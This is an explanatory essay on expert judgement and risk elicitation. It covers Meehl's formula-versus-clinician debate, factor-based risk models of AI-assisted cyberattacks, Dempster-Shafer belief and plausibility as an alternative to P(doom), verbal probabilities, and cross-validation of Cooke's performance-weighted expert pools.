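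These results are among the most consistent in social science, but close to half of the comparisons were roughly ties. In those cases, the argument for a formula is that it is cheaper and anyone can check it. Banks and finance companies have long used formulas with only a few cues to decide who gets credit, and Hogarth suspects they accepted the evidence because money was at stake.

The psychologist Robert Holt, an early critic of the comparisons, complained that researchers had developed the formulas on one set of cases and tested them on another, while the clinicians had no such chance to refine their method. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) raises a problem that matters more for elicitation. Most of the research compares predictions of who is ill. Such comparisons show little about whether a clinician or a formula gives better probabilities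 of illness, and they don't measure whether patients end up better off.

Recht argues that comparisons between experts and formulas favour formulas almost by definition, because researchers score both on averages. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and seven of them will reoffend. A rule that predicts all ten will reoffend is right 70% of the time. A psychologist might judge each man individually and predict that seven will reoffend. If the psychologist cannot tell which seven, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Making different predictions for the men improves the average only if the psychologist knows something relevant that is not in the records.

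The argument assumes that there are few possible outcomes, that the relevant facts are available in machine-readable form, and that the future resembles the past. It also assumes that the decision-maker's goal is average accuracy. Parole boards and lenders, who decide thousands of similar cases, come close to meeting these conditions. The authorities on Montserrat did not, because they faced one volcano and one mistake could have killed many people.

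### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula puts his chance of going this Friday at 90%. But he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will drop the estimate to nearly zero, while the formula's estimate stays at 90% because it has no cue for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people notice such facts, but he wanted to count how often their corrections turned out right. People can easily mistake an ordinary case for a broken-leg case. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases and an expert reverses ten of its yes-or-no predictions. If three of the ten involve a real broken leg, the formula would have been wrong in those three and right in an average of 5.6 of the other seven. The expert is right in the three and in only 1.4 of the others, so the reversals reduce the average number of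 correct answers from 5.6 to 4.4. The reversals help only if at least four of the ten cases involve a real broken leg.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* reports that psychologists have found formulas outperform clinicians even when the clinicians have additional information. This suggests that decisive exceptions are rare or that clinicians see too many false ones. It doesn't justify ignoring a fact as decisive as Glotz's broken leg. A sensible rule would let experts overrule the formula for a stated reason and require a record of how often they were right.

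Another compromise is to use the formula only for clear cases. Hogarth describes a faculty committee that suggested using a formula to admit the top 10% of applicants to a large academic programme and reject the bottom 10%, leaving the rest to the director of admissions. The director, who read every application, did not welcome the idea.

A formula also fails when the relationship between its cues and the outcome changes. In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon fitted 22 forecasting methods to the early part of each of 111 business and economic series and tested them on the rest. Simple methods that relied mainly on the last few observations beat many sophisticated ones that had fitted the early data more closely. Real series change, so a formula that fits the past very well may describe conditions that no longer hold.

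### Splitting a risk into factors

Meehl's formulas need many past cases with known outcomes, and a model of a judge needs many past judgements on the same cues. Risk analysts have neither for a disaster that has never happened, so they split the event into factors, ask experts about each one and combine the answers using the laws of probability. Many use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors leading to it. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, cite a review of 69 such networks for environmental risks. Experts supplied at least some of the probabilities in 59 of them, and 18 of those used no probabilities estimated from data.

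In 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a six-step method that applies this approach to harm from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to build risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack.

The analysts first chose nine scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type, looking for attacks that were common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. In one scenario, a fairly capable criminal group breaks into a small company through its internet-facing software, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

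Next they split the scenario into factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

They split the probability of success further into steps, such as getting into the network and moving from one machine to another. They assume the attacker must complete every step, so they multiply the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success in the step before.

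The third step is to estimate a baseline for each factor, meaning its value in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. The estimates come from incident reports, police and company data, and case studies, and a specialist reviews them. To test this review, the team secretly falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three falsified numbers.

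The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. These indicators can go out of date quickly. One AI system solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and another solved 55% in 2025. Once AI systems can solve all the tasks, evaluators can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish a dangerous system from a more dangerous one.

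In the fifth step, experts estimate the effect of AI. They consider an AI system that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that system. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates in each of the IDEA protocol's two rounds. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models in place of experts.

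The last step is a simulation in which a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's ranges, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected damage. From this, an analyst might conclude, for example, that expected damage has a 90% chance of exceeding $1 billion a year.

### How uncertainty multiplies

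Suppose five factors multiply to give the damage, and an expert's 90% range for each runs from a third of the best estimate to three times it. Multiplying the five low ends together, and then the five high ends, would give a range from 1/243 to 243 times the central estimate, because 3⁵ = 243. That range would be right only if an expert who was too low or too high on one factor was always equally so on all the others.

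If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms. The variances of independent logarithms add up, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of factors. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the product is uncertain by a factor of

3^√5 ≈ 12.

If every pair of factors has a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, the exponent becomes √(5 + 20ρ).

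| Correlation between factors | 90% range: median divided or multiplied by | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 243 | 264 |

The experts' ranges for the separate factors are the same in every row, and so is the median damage. But the mean, which is the figure a regulator would compare with a limit on expected harm, is nearly four times as high with a correlation of 0.3 as with none. A few very bad possibilities pull it up. Even in the first row, the mean is above the 75% quantile. Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in the ransomware scenario, where the mean of the human experts' distribution lay above its middle 50%. (The lognormal calculation is only rough for factors that are probabilities, because these cannot exceed 1.)

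Analysts therefore have to ask whether an expert who is wrong about one factor is likely to be wrong in the same direction about the others. The simulation partly reflects this by taking all its values from one expert at a time. If an optimist halves all five factors and a pessimist doubles them, their products differ from the central estimate by a factor of 32 in opposite directions, and the simulation keeps both extremes. If it chose an expert separately for each factor, the two views would often cancel out. However, the simulation draws each of an expert's factors independently, so it does not account for the possibility that the expert has underestimated AI at every step for the same reason.

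### What the factors bring to light

Splitting a risk into factors shows where experts disagree. In the ransomware scenario, they differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of that gap is unavoidable because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Researchers who want to reduce the uncertainty could start with those quantities.

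The separate estimates also expose mistakes. One expert gave a factor a value three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same value for all five tasks. Nobody would have spotted either problem in a single estimate of the total damage.

Defenders can use the formula's factors to decide where to spend money. If most attacks fail when the intruder tries to move between machines, and AI is likely to make that step easier, a company can strengthen its defences against that step first. The company couldn't learn this from an expert's estimate of total damage alone, although it could ask the expert to explain the estimate.

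### What the factors leave out

Splitting a question into smaller ones makes each easier to answer but can make the combined answer worse. Murray and colleagues point out that someone estimating whether a group of hackers will get into a network can draw on how often such groups succeed by any route. Once the analyst specifies the route, the estimate leaves out all the others. Experts may also imagine different methods at each step, so that the combined answer describes an attack nobody would carry out.

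Small biases also compound with each step when probabilities are multiplied. If an attack has ten steps and the true probability of success at each is 95%, the attacker succeeds about 60% of the time. An expert who estimates 90% for every step is only five points too low each time, but the product of those estimates is about 35%.

Analysts simplify the links between factors because they would otherwise have to ask experts too many questions. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no event that depends on n other yes-or-no factors needs 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination of factors. Two factors require 4 probabilities, five require 32 and ten require 1,024. Drury and colleagues review ways to reduce this number, but warn that doing so may leave out parts of the real system.

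The cyber models leave out an important link of this kind. If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, the attack becomes more profitable, and more criminals will try it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure how these two factors vary together. Companies that lose more money may also improve their defences, which would reduce the damage. An expert who estimates total damage directly can take both reactions into account, but nobody can check whether they did.

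A missing scenario is harder to notice than a missing link, because the calculation can be completed without it. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and acknowledges that this could exclude new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a worm. It thinks such attacks are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Even so, adding up the nine scenarios would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, however carefully the experts had estimated each factor. The ranges describe uncertainty about average damage rather than how much damage varies between attacks, so the team expects its method to underestimate risks that come mainly from rare, enormous losses.

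Formulas in Meehl's tradition earned their reputation on cases where researchers knew the outcomes. The cyber models have no such record yet, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. But data could contradict some of the models' predictions. One model predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to see the increase in their data. A rise will be hard to attribute to AI because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time, but if no rise appears, the estimates behind the prediction will need revision.

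## The case against asking for a single probability

Suppose two engineers each say there is a 10% chance that a valve will fail this year. One has records of 1,000 valves of the same model, 100 of which failed within a year. The other has never seen the model and chose 10% because most valves are fairly reliable. A plant manager could act on the first engineer's figure straight away, but should probably pay for tests before relying on the second's. A manager who receives only the two numbers cannot tell which is better supported.

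Critics of single probabilities think that experts on new or poorly understood risks are usually in the second engineer's position. Their figures imply knowledge that nobody has, and a poorly founded 10% has the same effect on a pooled estimate or a model as a well-founded one.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues against asking experts only for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, known in slang as "P(doom)". Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, therefore thinks that most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that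 it will not.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face is known to have a star, so this person can be 1/6 confident of rolling one. Up to four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Anyone who insists on a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces seen has a star.

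The first two figures come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim, here 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance. When there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

Unlike the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the evidence for and against a claim need not add up to 1. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the Belief in his guilt is 0.8. The other 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man.

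An expert can express all this in three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts such a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N).

A probability of 0.25 could therefore come from an expert who claims to know everything relevant, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who claims to know almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Lohn shows that two groups could have the same Belief in an AI catastrophe even if their probabilities of it differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

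The formula gives absurd results when there is no evidence against the event. An expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] has only weak evidence for a catastrophe, but the formula gives a probability of 0.15/0.15, or 100%. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give a more sensible 57.5%, but it would also change the die's probability from 1/3 to 5/12. Converting a triplet to a single probability therefore requires some convention about how to treat ignorance.

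### Two experts and one decision

Suppose fruit growers find an unfamiliar moth in their traps. They can spray every orchard now for $5 million, which would certainly prevent an outbreak, or they can wait and lose $10 million if one occurs. They ask two entomologists how strong the evidence is for and against an outbreak. Hana has seen cold winters kill similar moths and answers [0.1, 0.5, 0.4]. Luis has less evidence overall and answers [0.2, 0.2, 0.6].

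To combine the answers, the analyst multiplies each of Hana's numbers by each of Luis's and sorts the products:

- **Outbreak:** 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16
- **No outbreak:** 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48
- **Both ignorant:** 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- **Conflict:** 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12

Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three numbers by 0.88 so they add up to 1. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. If Hana and Luis had read the same reports, Lohn would use logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their values for C, N and I and rescales the results.

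Lohn gives no rule for turning the result into a decision. The growers could treat Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, although he warns that this is not always appropriate when experts conflict. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains how to choose between actions using a set of probabilities. One action is better if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. If neither action meets this test, the decision-maker needs a further rule, such as averaging over the set or preparing for the worst case.

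Waiting has an expected loss of $10 million times the probability of an outbreak, so spraying is better only if that probability is above 50%.

| Combining rule | Belief | Plausibility | Expected loss from waiting | Choice by averaging | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.18 | 0.45 | $1.8 to $4.5 million | Wait | Wait |
| Yager | 0.16 | 0.52 | $1.6 to $5.2 million | Wait | Spray |
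| Logarithmic pooling | 0.15 | 0.67 | $1.5 to $6.7 million | Wait | Spray |

Growers who prepare for the worst would wait under Dempster's rule and spray under Yager's, even though the experts' answers are the same. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 25% under both rules, so growers given only that figure would wait without learning how close the decision was. The triplets give growers more information, but they also mean that the analyst's choice of combining rule can determine whether growers spray.

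Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give varied and even paradoxical results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% certain that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and gives the tumour a Belief of 1, meaning certainty. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns nearly everything else to ignorance.

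Still, an analyst who has only one number from each expert has to guess what the remainder means. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, both rules give a combined Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 0.04 each.

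### Showing the spread

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, favours asking experts for numbers, but only on topics they know enough about to make informed predictions. A triplet would at least let experts say when they don't know enough.

Where experts can predict, Morgan would usually show the decision-maker each expert's distribution instead of combining them. Like O'Hagan, he worries that a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement, especially if the experts use very different models of the science. He says combined distributions should never be used as inputs to non-linear models. Suppose one hydrologist expects light rain on dry soil and another expects heavy rain on wet soil. Pooling rainfall and soil moisture separately would create combinations that neither expects, and these would enter a flood model as real possibilities.

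Agreement can also hide uncertainty. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan reports that consensus judgements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may often be narrower than the ones scientists give when he questions them individually. He advises the panel to question its authors separately before they work towards a consensus.

Morgan doesn't think scenarios without probabilities are a good substitute. The more detail a story contains, the more probable it seems, and the harder it becomes to imagine other routes to the same outcome. He suggests bounding analysis instead. To project electricity demand, for example, analysts would list everything that could make it very high or very low, then have critics review the lists repeatedly. This produces a range of values without estimating how likely each one is.

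### Words are worse

Experts who distrust precise numbers often use words instead. In 1951, US intelligence officials agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, the analyst Sherman Kent later asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether official definitions solve this problem. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports containing terms such as "very unlikely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. An answer of 1% to 15% shares 10 percentage points with that range, and the two together span 19,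 so the overlap is 53%.

Readers' ranges often differed from the official ones, even when the official range followed the words in brackets. The average overlap was 66% with the range in brackets and 32% with the words alone. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up made little difference.

Although this evidence counts against words and Lohn's triplets are numbers, it raises doubts about his claim that the triplets have the advantage of using terms people already know, "belief" and "plausibility". People can easily misread a familiar word that has a technical meaning. A Plausibility of 1 means only that there is no evidence against a claim, so any danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 1. An official could easily take it to mean that disaster is nearly certain. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policies, but the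 numbers would be a poor reason for those policies if they reflected only a lack of research.

### Does every decision imply a probability?

Supporters of probabilities reply that decision-makers cannot avoid using them. If the growers care only about expected losses, waiting implies that they put the chance of an outbreak at 50% or less, and spraying implies 50% or more.

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) apply this argument to food safety in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. Suppose scientists estimate that people's exposure to a chemical is 10 units and that the safe dose is 20. An official has to judge whether the estimates could be so wrong that exposure exceeds the safe dose. If the scientists do not say how likely that is, the official must guess, knowing less than they do about what could have gone wrong. Morgan recalls that the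 climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the same complaint about emissions scenarios whose creators refused to say which were more likely.

Critics often cite the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Benford and colleagues point out that Knight himself allowed risk to be called "objective" probability and uncertainty "subjective" probability. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper about sea-level rise, calls "deep uncertainty" a "fig leaf" for unstructured guesswork. It argues that experts cannot fail to know a subjective probability, because it only expresses their own uncertainty.

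In practice, EFSA is more flexible. Its experts may give a range of probabilities and widen it when the evidence is weak. If they cannot quantify a source of uncertainty, they must say so and avoid words such as "unlikely". In 2008, for example, EFSA reported that people in a high-exposure scenario would consume more than the tolerable daily amount of melamine, an industrial chemical, but that it did not know whether this scenario might occur in Europe. Benford and colleagues add that if there is no evidence, experts cannot give a probability, but they cannot draw a scientific conclusion either.

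The argument that every choice implies a probability depends on how people choose. Growers who prepare for the worst case might spray without believing that an outbreak is more likely than not. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices, because red and black would each need a probability below 50%. The economist Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to such choices in 1961.

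Climate scientists sometimes choose this way too. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) gave them a series of choices that depended on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. A "non-negligible proportion" made choices that no set of single probabilities could explain, because what they knew was ambiguous. Followers of Savage could call these choices irrational and ask the scientists to reconsider. But unless the scientists do, an analyst who demands exact probabilities will record beliefs they don't hold.

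### What a range of probabilities means

If the growers ask what share of their 400 orchards the moth will infest, an expert can give a 90% range of 5% to 30%. The ends of this range are quantiles, and the growers can check the range by counting the infested orchards after the harvest. If they instead ask for the probability of an outbreak and the expert says "between 20% and 60%", they cannot check that range this way.

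Hanea and colleagues concede this weakness in IDEA's bounds for one-off events, but point out that other methods also allow imprecision, for example by having experts assign an event to a bin such as 10% to 20%. IDEA differs in letting the expert, rather than the analyst, decide how wide the range is.

For a bet on one event, only the average of an expert's distribution over its probability matters. An expert who considers 20% and 60% equally likely to be the right figure should bet as if the probability were 40%. The rest of the distribution matters when similar cases follow. Suppose the second engineer's general knowledge of valves is about as informative as seeing one failure in ten. If one more valve of this model fails, the first engineer's estimate rises only from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001, or 10.1%, while the second's rises from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18%. Probability theory can therefore distinguish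 a well-founded 10% from a poorly founded one, provided there is a series of similar cases, but an unprecedented catastrophe does not belong to an obvious series.

Ranges are also hard to score. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% can calculate only a range of expected scores for each forecast, and so may be unable to tell which forecast to give. Singh and colleagues confirm earlier proofs that no scoring rule can then guarantee that an honest range is the best answer. In their solution, the decision-maker announces the probability of using each of several decision rules, such as averaging or preparing for the worst. One rule is then drawn at random, and the score depends on which it is. Because the forecaster doesn't know which rule will be drawn, reporting the true range becomes the best strategy. Supporters of single probabilities therefore go too far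 if they say that nothing else can be scored, although one rainy day still can't show whether 50% to 70% was right.

### What would count as evidence

Supporters of probabilities want scores on questions with known answers. Lohn says his main aim is to help people understand risks and find out why they disagree, not to improve accuracy, and he sees arguments both ways on accuracy. Experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, but they may find it easier to judge how reliable their evidence is than whether a claim is true. He accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool. Researchers could compare the two by giving some officials probabilities and others triplets for the same risks, then checking what each group understood.

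They could also test whether experts' statements of ignorance contain useful information. If they do, 10% forecasts with high stated ignorance should change more as news arrives than 10% forecasts with low stated ignorance. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Hanea and colleagues found no significant relationship between the width of people's intervals and their accuracy in the US intelligence tournament. However, that analysis compared different people, some of whom may prefer wide intervals. A better test would compare each forecaster's wide intervals with their own narrow ones.

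## Does accuracy on test questions show whom to trust?

An expert who does well on ten seed questions may have a skill that carries over to the target questions, or may just have been lucky. The best test would be to compare a performance-weighted pool with an equally weighted one against the true values of the target questions, but these are rarely known in time. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, mentions only a few studies in which the target values later became known.

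The easiest substitute is an in-sample test, which scores the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools on the same seed questions that set the performance weights. Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) on 32 of them, typically 3.4 times the score of equal weighting.

A good score on the test questions proves little, because the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the best score on those same questions. Suppose ten experts are equally overconfident, and their 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one expert misses no more than one of ten test questions is 80%. That expert will look well calibrated and may receive all the weight, but will miss three of the next ten questions on average.

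Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which sets the weights on some of the seed questions and tests them on the others.

### Leaving out one question at a time

In 2008, Clemen tested whether performance weighting works on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question from a panel's set, recalculated the weights and used the new weighted pool to predict the missing answer, then repeated this for every question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting on 9 of the 14 panels he tried. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would happen 21% of the time.

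Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock-market gurus never seem able to beat. Cooke replied that an expert winemaker can blend grapes into an excellent wine, but nobody would expect to improve that wine by mixing bottles.

Lin and Cheng applied Clemen's technique to more panels. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting on 28 panels, but the advantage was no longer clear when they extended the test to 40. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they questioned whether seed questions were worth the effort of writing, although both kinds of pool did significantly better than the best single expert. Colson and Cooke distrust these results because many of the scores differ greatly from those in the original studies.

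Cooke also argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of heads and another 20%. The analyst weights the experts in proportion to the probability each gave to the observed tosses, which is a simpler rule than the classical model's. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights and their pooled forecast is a 50% chance of heads.

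Now remove one of the tails. The remaining five heads and four tails give the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pool's probability of heads is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

That leaves only 0.32 for the missing tail. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so the pool favours the wrong outcome on every toss. Over ten tosses, the pool gives the actual results only about 1% of the probability that equal weighting gives them, since (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

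Weights on real panels can be just as sensitive. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with 23 seed questions, one expert had 77% of the weight. Removing a single question could reduce that to 41% or raise it to 100%. An expert who answered the removed question badly tends to gain weight, so the pool relies more on that expert when it is used to predict that question.

However, the coin example starts from an exact tie, which is the worst case for performance weighting. After eight heads and two tails, the first expert keeps nearly all the weight whichever toss is left out. If the analyst scores each toss separately, leaving one out gives the correct expected score for weights set on nine tosses, averaged over every record that ten tosses could produce. But Clemen scored all of a panel's predictions together for statistical accuracy, so errors that count against performance weighting can accumulate.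 Cooke constructed an artificial panel for which performance weights and equal weights are identical, yet leaving out one question at a time gave performance weighting a far lower score. Leaving out one question at a time probably does understate how well performance weighting works, but nobody has shown by how much on real panels.

### Splitting the questions into two sets

Cooke instead divided the seed questions in half. For 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, he set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 runs, which he calculated would happen only 0.12% of the time if the methods were equally good.

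That calculation treats the two runs on each panel as independent, although they involve the same experts. If we count panels instead, performance weighting won both runs on nine, lost both on two and split the other two. Winning nine or more of the eleven panels that weren't split would happen by luck about 3% of the time. The result still favours Cooke, but much less decisively. One of the nine wins also means little, because neither pool's statistical accuracy on that panel, which concerned soil, was above 0.001 in either half.

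In the largest test, *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the questions, which for ten seed questions means 1,022 splits. Performance weighting did better on 45 of 62 studies. To save computing time, they had divided studies with many seed questions into smaller ones, so some panels counted more than once. Colson and Cooke removed these and the studies that overlapped with their own collection, and performance weighting did better on 31 of the remaining 40.

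Colson and Cooke then corrected minor errors in the same program and ran it on their 33 newer panels. When they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, performance weighting won on 26 panels, which would happen about 0.1% of the time by chance. Cooke and colleagues later expanded the collection to 49 panels, and performance weighting won on 42. If the results for the first 33 did not change, it won on all 16 added panels.

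The share of questions used to set the weights affects the result, as the figures for the 33 panels show.

| Seed questions used to set the weights | Panels on which performance weighting won | Typical ratio of its combined score to equal weighting's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 20 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 26 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |

Colson and Cooke prefer 80% because the weights are then fairly steady and close to those from the full set of questions. These are good reasons, but Colson and Cooke proposed the 80% rule in the same paper that reports the 26 wins. With 30%, the 20 wins could easily be luck.

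The first row is surprising because performance weighting was already ahead with 10% of the seed questions, which is only one or two questions for most of these panels. With a single question, the accuracy score shows only whether the truth fell inside or outside an expert's 90% range, which can hardly measure skill. Part of the advantage must come from something cruder, such as dropping the experts who missed that question and pooling fewer, narrower distributions.

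### Narrower ranges or better ones?

On new questions, performance weighting produces more informative pools but not more accurate ones. In the 2017 data, its pools were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones when at least half the seed questions were used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues equate this with roughly halving the width of the 90% ranges. But in the 2021 data, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Doubling the informativeness and multiplying by 0.43/0.54 gives a ratio of 1.6, close to the 1.63 that the 2021 paper reports for the combined score, so the whole advantage comes from narrower ranges.

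Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest, and 0.43 is close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average in the long run. But these tests are poor at detecting overconfidence. If eight of a panel's ten seed questions are used to set the weights, only two are left for testing, and on two questions the accuracy score can take only five values. A perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.56. A pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would average about 0.40, and if it were twice as informative as the calibrated pool, it would have the higher combined score.

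Colson and Cooke acknowledge that such a small test has little power to detect differences in accuracy, but reply that this affects both pools equally. However, it affects the two parts of the score differently. Two questions are enough to measure informativeness well, because it hardly depends on the true answers, but they give only a rough measure of accuracy. Smaller tests therefore favour the narrower pool more.

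Larger tests are more reassuring. Each of Cooke's half-splits left at least eight questions for testing. In those 26 runs, the performance-weighted pool was more accurate 13 times, equally accurate 6 times and less accurate 7 times. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014) reports that the performance-weighted pool was also more accurate and more informative on the Asian carp panel, although it did somewhat worse on new questions than on those used to set the weights.

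The choice of accuracy measure does not seem to explain the results either. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* compared five measures on the 49 panels, and performance weighting had better statistical accuracy on all of them except the CRPS.

### When the gain disappears

Performance weighting helps most when a panel has one very good expert. In the 2021 data, its combined score on new questions was typically 2.0 times that of equal weighting on panels where the best expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times on the others. The ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The numbers of experts and seed questions mattered less.

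The San Diego panel, with eight experts and ten seed questions, shows what can happen without such an expert. Its best expert had a statistical accuracy of just 0.03. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting had a combined score of 0.61 and equal weighting 0.36. On new questions, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting, no matter how many seed questions were used to set the weights. With 80% of them, its average score was only 0.44 times that of equal weighting. Colson and Cooke do not claim to know exactly why the method failed there.

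Cooke suggests how such a failure could happen in his discussion of another panel, Fistula, whose eight experts all scored poorly. When he used only one or two seed questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 attempts. An expert may have answered those questions well, received most of the weight and then done badly on the rest. When he used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting on this panel, so more seed questions can help even when the experts score poorly.

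Cross-validation can support performance weighting in general, but Cooke and colleagues accept that it doesn't validate a specific set of weights. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to set the weights using 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. An official who asks why one scientist's opinion outweighed all the others may be told that someone else would have received the most weight if three different seed questions had been left out.

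Colson and Cooke suggest running the cross-validation for each new panel, which is a sensible precaution. If performance weighting beats equal weighting in-sample but not on the withheld questions, the analyst might use equal weights. This check would have revealed the problem on the San Diego panel.

### Shuffling the answers

Splitting ten questions leaves too few to set the weights or to test them. Cooke and colleagues avoid this by using all the questions at once to test whether differences between experts are larger than luck would produce.

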